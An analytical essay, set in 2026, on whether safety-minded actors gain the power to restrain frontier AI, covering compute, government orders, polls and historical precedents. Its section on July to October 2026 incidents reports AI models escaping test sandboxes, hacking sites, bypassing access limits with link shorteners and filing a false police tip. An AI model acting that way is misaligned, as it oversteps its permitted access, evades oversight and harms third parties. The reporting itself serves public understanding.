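# Whether safety-minded actors gain the power to restrain frontier AI as its risks grow

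## What it means to be able to constrain AI development

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. These systems write software, work through research problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Many people expect them to become more dangerous as they improve. Many also expect that, as the danger grows, those who want to hold the technology back will gain power. Whether the second expectation is sound depends a good deal on what "power" means. People can sign a letter, help to draft a law or order a company to withdraw a product, but only some of these acts change what a company does.

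### Who builds frontier AI, and what people fear from it

A developer, or "lab", is a company or state body that trains frontier AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted only five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce a system. Chinese companies also build strong models.

Few firms build frontier AI, mainly because of the computing power it requires. Training a frontier model and serving it to customers both take very large clusters of specialised chips. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computers at the biggest site, which Amazon and Anthropic have at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego averages about 800. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin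 more than twice the size of New Carlisle for 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a site like New Carlisle costs about $45 billion, which few firms can raise. This somewhat helps anyone who wants to restrain AI, because the builders are few, their sites are visible by satellite and their chips come from a narrow supply chain. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this dependence on computing power a significant source of leverage.

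Lawmakers have tried to use the same fact to decide whom a rule should cover. A training-compute threshold imposes duties or bans above a certain amount of computation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor proxy for danger. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have rules cover companies based on how much they spend on research or computing.

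Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, singles out four dangers in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the possibility that a model deceives its developers, including during training. People disagree about how to measure such risks and when they will arrive. Officials have responded most to the danger of cyberattacks so far, after Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software.

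Developers have responded to these dangers with safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and METR found that twelve companies had published theirs.

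Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to be among the stricter ones on paper. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each level and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the company has revised it freely. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026.

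### A test for capacity

Restraint here means any limit that makes frontier AI development slower, narrower or more conditional than its developers would otherwise choose. An actor has the capacity to constrain development if it can impose restraint that holds even when a developer would rather not comply. The test is whether development would go differently, against the developer's wishes, because the actor chose so.

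An actor has capacity over a step a developer wants to take, such as releasing a model, if the developer would take it when left alone but would drop, delay or weaken it if the actor intervened, despite still wanting to go ahead. The actor need not have used this power. A regulator that has never refused a licence may have plenty of capacity, though an outsider will find that hard to prove. If a developer slows down because it thinks slowing down is wise, nobody has constrained it.

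The US government met the test in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed with the directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported way round the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more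 harmless requests. Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks and got back a somewhat narrower one because officials wanted this, against the developer's wishes.

However, the order did not stop Anthropic from training models, and it left rival products on sale, even though Anthropic's tests found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. An actor that can restrain one developer may still be unable to restrain frontier development as a whole. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between individual restraint, which a single cautious actor can practise alone, and collective restraint, which has to bind several actors at once. If one company stops and the others continue, any danger from the others remains.

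Other cases are harder to judge. Later that June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers approved by the administration. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the company did so at the administration's request and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Although this was a request rather than an order, it came two weeks after the government had in effect banned a competitor's models, and no one can observe what OpenAI would have done without that example. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement that has developed since then as a de facto licensing system. Its official basis is a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August but had not published as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains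 hidden* (2026).

Voice, influence and will are easy to mistake for the capacity to constrain AI development. Having a voice means being heard. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development when necessary. The statement drew attention to the problem but did not require any company to act.

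Influence is the ability to sway others who have capacity. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By his account, the company had influence, but it could not have imposed those duties on its rivals if the legislatures had declined.

An actor may have the capacity to constrain AI development without the will to use it. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June was a scaled-back version with no new mandatory rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR. Ten days later his Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models, though the president's legal powers had not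 grown in the meantime.

### The ladder of restraint

An actor that can make a developer publish a document may not be able to make it stop a training run, so any claim about power over AI should specify how much restraint the actor can impose. Most of the constraints people have tried or proposed fall into five levels of increasing strength.

1. Disclosure. California's SB 53, one of the laws Anthropic supported, makes developers publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents.
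2. Outside testing. Executive Order 14409, the one Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this stops short of licensing and leaves gaps if major developers decline.
3. Blocking a release. The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did this for 18 days. Amodei wants a permanent version in statute: compulsory third-party tests for his four dangers, and a government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.
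4. Limiting the pace of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace that same month, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported.
5. Halting it. Carlsmith cites a proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international treaty, with both the United States and China inside it, that would stop further progress altogether.

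The examples on the two highest steps are proposals. How much a measure restrains a developer is also separate from whether the developer can refuse it. Anthropic removed its old pause pledge, which sat near the top of the ladder, by issuing a new version of its own document. A disclosure law sits at the bottom, but a developer that dislikes it has to get the law changed or break it.

One weakness of the third step is that it comes late. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties, if they emerge, will probably do so during training. A developer barred from selling a model can still run it in-house, for instance to speed up its own research, and automated research is on Amodei's list of dangers. Limiting the pace of development would cover more than a ban on sales, but it needs more inspection. Amodei's plan therefore starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like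 access who check that each company keeps its promises. Without this checking, known as verification, competitors would have to trust each other to keep to an agreed pace.

### Who counts as safety-minded

An actor is safety-minded if it wants frontier AI slowed, stopped or made subject to conditions where it judges the danger too high, even if it also has other motives. Requiring safety to be the only motive would exclude almost everyone in the field. Some actors are still hard to classify.

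Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic and also builds it. Amodei argues that abstaining would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. He says the company therefore looks for a middle way and tries to get firms to compete on safety. Sacks has called this a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does fit the definition of a safety-minded actor, since it has asked for a law that would let the government block its own products. Its record is more mixed when restraint has worked against its own interests. It gave up the pause pledge when rivals seemed unlikely to follow, and it contested the June order, though it objected to the evidence and the procedure rather than to the government having such a power. Anthropic probably wants restraint that applies to everyone, and is less willing to support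 restraint that applies only to itself.

Residents who block a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills do not count as safety-minded actors. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. He may be right, but worrying about bills or jobs is different from judging that frontier models are too dangerous to build. A developer could in principle resolve a complaint about bills by paying the difference, and Anthropic has already pledged to cover rate increases. Such residents may still have real power over one site, but whether that changes AI development as a whole depends on whether the developer can build elsewhere.

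A state that denies advanced chips to a rival in order to stay ahead slows one country's developers and hopes to speed its own, and that motive alone does not make it safety-minded. But the measure does not reveal the motive. Amodei lists export controls on chips, along with transparency laws, among the policies that safety advocates have pushed for. Judging the motive requires looking at what the state does to its own developers, and even that can be unclear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, found observers who saw the June order as further punishment of a company already in a fight with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author and a former member of the administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare" or extreme national-security hawkishness. He also guessed that people who fear human extinction from AI might welcome the order regardless,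 since it could slow things down.

### The expectation as an argument

Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck. He writes that it "might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world", as evidence of the threats accumulates and AI affects people's lives more directly. Amodei thinks this change has begun, and reports that many policymakers are more open to acting now that the risks are hard to deny. But more political will is only part of what must happen for safety-minded actors to gain the power to restrain frontier AI as its risks grow. That expectation has five premises, and each could fail even if the others held.

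| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Danger is perceived. | A warning incident, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, that leaves beliefs where they were; worry that follows headlines more than danger |
| 2. Perception changes what powerful actors want. | Leaders who call the danger grave and speed up anyway; voters who say they worry and vote on other things |
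| 3. Those who want restraint can prevail. | Popular measures that keep losing to money, lobbying or competing priorities |
| 4. Their power becomes rules that bind every developer that matters. | Rules that depend on consent, lapse with a change of government or miss foreign developers |
| 5. This happens while restraint is still feasible. | Dangerous capabilities that become cheap, widespread or self-accelerating before the rules take hold |

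The first premise concerns perceived risk, the danger that decision-makers or the public believe exists, which may be greater or smaller than the real danger. The second premise is less obvious than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out, a country that takes the danger seriously has a strong argument for rushing towards superintelligence if it expects its rival to rush and to handle it worse. Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge suggests that companies face similar pressure. On timing, Amodei worries that governments' early measures are already at least a year out of step with the technology. Carlsmith doubts that even a successful halt could last for decades, given how many actors might eventually build dangerous systems and how hard it is to monitor research into algorithms.

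The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each justifies less confidence in the conclusion. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The premises are surely not independent, and the joint probability would be higher than that, because one frightening incident could shift public belief, official priorities and legislative votes within the same month. The answer also depends on the step of the ladder. Some places already have the power to compel disclosure, and a person could reasonably expect that power to spread while doubting that anyone will gain the power to halt development.

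The opposite expectation is that power shifts towards developers as AI grows more capable. Part of the case comes from Amodei, who warns that AI could suddenly give enormous power to whoever controls it "while routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight", though the actors he fears include governments. Expertise may also favour developers, since Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a government short of people who understand the technology. The government's dependence on AI may favour them too. Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. If an agency relies on a model, ordering its withdrawal would disrupt the agency's own work.

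The events of June 2026 offer some support for each side. A company that investors had recently valued at $965 billion shut off its two best models within hours of receiving a government letter that did not explain the concern in detail. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are already too powerful for the state to control. But when the government began to relent two weeks later, it first allowed the return of Mythos 5, the more powerful model, because it wanted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to have it.

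## How growing danger becomes perceived risk

A danger can grow for a long time before anyone acts on it. Someone has to find evidence of it, other people have to believe the evidence, and the issue then has to compete with everything else they care about. The first two premises, that people perceive the danger and that this changes what powerful actors want, depend on all of these steps. It therefore helps to distinguish the actual danger, the evidence of it, belief in it (perceived risk), and its salience, meaning how much it affects how people vote or what officials work on.

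Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models misused real websites, and the company did not notice any evidence of it until later. People's beliefs can also differ from their experience. For the first Anthropic Public Record, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Some 56% worried that reliance on AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, yet only about a fifth of them expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Official attention to safety can also decline while models grow more capable. Governments began a series of AI summits in 2023 with safety as the subject, and have since moved away from it.

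### Worry and priorities in the polls

The same survey gives the most detailed recent picture of what Americans fear from AI. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. Anyone at least "somewhat worried" counted as worried, which is a low bar. Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by dependency and then misinformation (52%). For each of the other 17 harms, including AI "going rogue", most people were not worried. Americans were more likely to fear that criminals, governments or terrorists would misuse AI than that people would lose control of it.

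The public supports AI regulation in general more than it supports a large government role in most particular areas. Anthropic found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Anthropic campaigns for regulation, so it has a reason to welcome high figures, though its large sample leaves little room for chance error. When YouGov asked about eight particular areas, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety. Asked to pick the three steps that would best make AI serve humanity, 47% chose legal liability for companies, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 27% chose slowing AI development. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, and 20% trusted the federal government. A politician could satisfy much of this public with a child-safety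 law and legal action against AI companies.

The evidence from other countries is thinner. In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to about half in the United States and Italy, with a median of 34%. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Their main fears also included job loss and dependency, but people who choose to use Claude do not represent the world's public.

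None of these questions made people weigh AI against other problems. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. On election night, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that, among about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

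Concern about AI may still lie behind some of the other answers. A worker who expects to lose her job to a machine could well name the economy as her main concern. In another Gallup poll, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Seven in ten Americans also oppose an AI data centre in their area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). These concerns put real pressure on politicians, but not specifically to limit dangerous models.

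Officials can act on frontier AI even when its salience is low. The US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in a year when voters cared far more about prices than about AI. But low salience means that officials who prefer to do nothing about frontier AI will probably not lose an election over it.

### Expectations of what AI will become

Fear of advanced AI also depends on whether a person expects it to arrive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with Anthropic's staff. The researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees mostly the same questions in August 2026, according to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations of its future. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030,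 against 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups probably hold similar theories of the labour market. But they have had different experiences with AI. Among the staff, 59% reported that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. If experience explains the gap, public expectations should rise as more people use capable systems, which would support the first premise. However, people who join an AI company may already have expected a lot from AI, and they have a financial interest in being right.

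Even if expectations rise, worry may not. In the YouGov survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, against 70% of people who never used it. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 about a related "night and day" difference between the public, which increasingly fears AI is uncontrollable, and experts, who are much more optimistic. Early adopters are unusual, so people who pick up the tools later may not be as calm. But familiarity could plausibly convince people that AI is powerful while making them less afraid of it. In that case, advocates of restraint would need something else to change minds, and many expect a warning incident to do it.

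### How events open a chance for policy

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams in government: problems people want solved, proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and swings in the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets advocates join the three. Windows tend to close quickly, so advocates without a proposal ready usually miss them. Growing danger affects only the problem stream, and Kingdon's account gives no reason to expect proposals and politics to keep pace.

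In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that the response depended heavily on who was organised to use the event. Scientists and engineers were ready to press for new policy after an earthquake, but there was no comparable group of advocates for hurricane policy.

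In his 1972 essay on environmental politics, "Up and Down with Ecology", Anthony Downs explained why public attention to a problem fades. His issue-attention cycle begins with a problem that only experts notice. The public then discovers it with alarm and believes that it can be solved quickly. Once people learn how much a solution would require, they lose interest and turn to another issue. Downs thought this happened most readily when the problem hurts only a minority at any one time and arises from arrangements that benefit many others. Frontier AI fits that description, since its gravest harms lie in the future and its products are useful now. But Downs observed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm often outlive it, so a short period of attention could be enough if it produces a lasting, binding law.

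### Mythos Preview and the case for mandatory testing

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview gave advocates an opening of this kind in 2026. Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company believed AI might eventually help someone build a biological weapon or might act dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Laws written at that stage could have imposed pointless work and missed the real hazards. He had seen the same problem with Anthropic's voluntary policy, where rigid requirements could direct nearly all compliance effort to unimportant matters. Disclosure would build up evidence that legislators could later use to write narrower and stronger rules.

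Mythos Preview then showed that frontier models could seriously threaten cybersecurity, with possible effects on finance, infrastructure and national security. Amodei called the evidence "undeniable" and concluded in a June essay that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed rules modelled on aircraft regulation, moving from the first step on the ladder of restraint to the second and third. His plan would also guard against political favouritism and require companies to protect their models from theft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial funding to support it.

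All three of Kingdon's streams are visible here. The problem came from the model, Anthropic had a proposal ready, and a public backlash against unregulated AI changed the politics. Amodei called it "a unique window of opportunity". The window opened without a disaster, because the evidence came from what a developer learned about its own model. But that June the federal government produced only a request for voluntary testing and an emergency order against one company.

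Amodei's change of position is a weak test of the second premise. He writes that he and others had "strongly suspected" for years where AI was heading, so Mythos Preview changed his view of what he could usefully ask for more than his view of how dangerous AI would become. The Trump administration is a better test because it had been less convinced. It shut down Fable 5 just after declining to write mandatory rules, so it had evidently come to see that model as a security matter.

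The same evidence can also make a government want AI more. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software is valuable for the same reason it is dangerous, as the early return of Mythos 5 showed. Amodei's essay asks for brakes on releases, but it also argues that democracies must keep their lead because a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one without it. Perceiving the danger changed what these actors wanted, but it gave them reasons both to restrain AI and to keep building it.

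### The incidents of July to October 2026

A second set of evidence came from models that misbehaved while their makers tested them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and break into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. That led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Fortune (2026) reported. It found three incidents in which Claude had got out. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported further cases involving both companies' models and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

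One possible excuse was that the models believed they were in a simulation. When Anthropic reassessed its incidents in September, it edited a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the setting was real. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic added that Claude had stuck to the exercise, had not hidden its actions and had sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic also installed a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test and blocks them before they run, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

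Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covered milder behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told the White House and each agency, and judged the real-world impact minimal.

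In one case, the model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Sizov, 2026, InternetUA, in Ukrainian). Anthropic found the new cases in a review it began in July, and conceded that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. It then cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension is to last until the company can be sure of controlling its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

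Few steps separated danger from action in this case, because the organisation that found the evidence also believed it, had the authority to respond, and gave up relatively little by doing so. This does not amount to a power to constrain, since nobody compelled Anthropic to act and the company can restore access when it likes. The suspension also covers only Anthropic's own evaluations, so rival developers can run theirs as before.

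The October report was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition. The actions came to light in a review of past activity rather than in a sudden accident, they did little damage, and the White House heard about them privately. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That was probably responsible, but it left the public with few identifiable victims and little of a story to follow.

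### Why warnings may fail to persuade

Repeated incidents may make the public lose interest. Between July and October, people heard of one escape or intrusion after another without seeing a catastrophe, and Downs's cycle suggests they would grow bored. Anthropic seems to have become more attentive instead. It rated the October cases as significantly less severe than the earlier ones, yet responded by disconnecting every internal evaluation from the live web. But specialists, unlike voters, watch for such incidents as part of their job. The large YouGov survey took place before any of these incidents, so it can't show how they affected the public. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, which should give a better idea.

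An incident can also be mistaken for one company's failure. The June order singled out Anthropic in this way. The July incidents suggested a wider problem, because OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar behaviour. Once outside testers had reported cases at both companies, it became hard to blame one careless laboratory. This depended on Anthropic's willingness to look and to publish what it found. A less candid company might have let its rival take the blame.

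People may also fit each new incident into what they already believe. By mid-September, after more warnings about rogue AI and a resignation at Anthropic, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported a slower pace. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had seen the same news but opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The industry also disagrees about the public's mood. Amodei thinks people worry because they correctly see real risks, while others think AI needs better marketing. People who are less worried can point to the minimal damage described in the October report, while those who are more worried can point to how long the behaviour went unnoticed.

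This serious difficulty applies mainly to people with a settled position. Most Americans do not seem to have taken sides by party. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 11 points on government involvement and only five on fear of job loss. New evidence can still move people who have not taken sides, at least until party leaders give them a reason to treat AI as a partisan question.

The hardest case is a catastrophe with no smaller warning before it. Cyberattacks vary in size, so minor intrusions can alert people to the possibility of a major one. A biological attack might come without such a warning, and Amodei notes that attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. Loss of control could also be abrupt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that a model's relevant abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale.

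Testing is a partial answer, because it can reveal a danger before anyone suffers from it, as happened with Mythos Preview. But test results are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. Amodei accepts that AI may soon need much stricter controls, closer to those on weaponisable nuclear material, but he does not want to "get ahead of ourselves" by imposing them yet. Waiting for clear evidence worked tolerably well for cyber risk, where the proof arrived before a disaster. If a danger gives no early sign, though, legislators who wait for evidence would start writing the rules too late.

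## Whether restraint followed risk in other technologies

Governments have waited for evidence of danger before, with very different results. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air nine years after one test alarmed the world. Cigarette makers held off most restrictions for decades after researchers tied smoking to lung cancer. The size of the danger does not explain the difference. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. Smoking kills 480,000 Americans a year, by the usual official estimate.

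### Nuclear tests

Alarm over nuclear fallout began in 1954 with Bravo, a fifteen-megaton American test in the Pacific. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one man's death. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that such tests harmed health, though its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in American wheat and milk, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

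Public protest pressured leaders but did not determine their decisions. President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, while the Pentagon thought that tests kept the United States ahead. The three powers began a voluntary moratorium in 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended it in September 1961 by resuming tests during the Berlin crisis, under pressure from his military. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

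The treaty of August 1963 proved more durable, but it covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. Inspectors seemed necessary to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and Khrushchev hated the idea of them on Soviet soil. The powers therefore left underground tests out of the treaty and continued them, at greater expense. Burr and Montford consider the treaty a public-health success that also helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground tests became routine. Public pressure to end testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry, as Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) notes. Many campaigners had hoped to end the arms race, but the treaty removed the harm that had won them public support.

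France and China stayed outside the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years. President Kennedy had sought a ban partly to hold back China's weapons programme, and China's leaders knew this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, cites a related argument about AI by Boudreaux and colleagues that a proposal which locks in one country's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals.

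### Ozone and DuPont's change of position

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, asked regulators to wait two or three years for better science. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how customers acted before regulators did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, other brands followed, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out nonessential aerosol uses.

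This early success removed much of the pressure for further restraint. Public interest waned, and new scientific reports cut the expected ozone loss to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes. In 1984, an observer could fairly have said that restraint had stalled.

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the discovery prompted political action despite this uncertainty.

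DuPont had changed sides a year earlier. In September 1986 it still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but it supported worldwide limits because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulation had provided. Limits also made commercial sense for DuPont. The main CFCs were barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them. Customers would not pay that price while cheap CFCs remained on sale. DuPont also feared that the United States would impose stricter rules on its own.

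In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would completely phase out CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had refused to halt production. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* attributes the reversal to new measurements of ozone loss over populated areas. A company official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the measurements fully explain the reversal, since DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes. Both accounts could be partly true. The science probably affected the timing, and the prospect of a better business made the evidence easier to accept.

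### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists restrained themselves before anyone had shown that their work did harm. By 1973, researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking for a pause until scientists could assess the hazards. Researchers everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and voted to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in July 1976.

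The guidelines matched precautions to the risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous work required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Congress never turned the guidelines into law. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). But the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. When Martin Cline broke the rules in 1980 by trying the technique on two patients, he lost grant money. Companies, which did not need NIH grants, submitted their proposals voluntarily.

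Some scientists had objected to the drawbacks of caution from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that people who believed in their mission to control cancer ought to accept some risk. As experiments continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, slowly at first and then rapidly in the early 1980s. Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH at the time. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson himself thought that the Asilomar rules had made it harder to find out what the risks were.

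*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by waiting and by using it. Holding back preserves the option of stopping later, but the society gives up benefits and some of the learning, which is a difficulty for any pause. According to the paper, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm. Asilomar looks overcautious in the same way. However, the biologists of 1975 could not have known how it would turn out, and a short delay gave up little in return for protection against possible harm.

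### Tobacco and greenhouse gases

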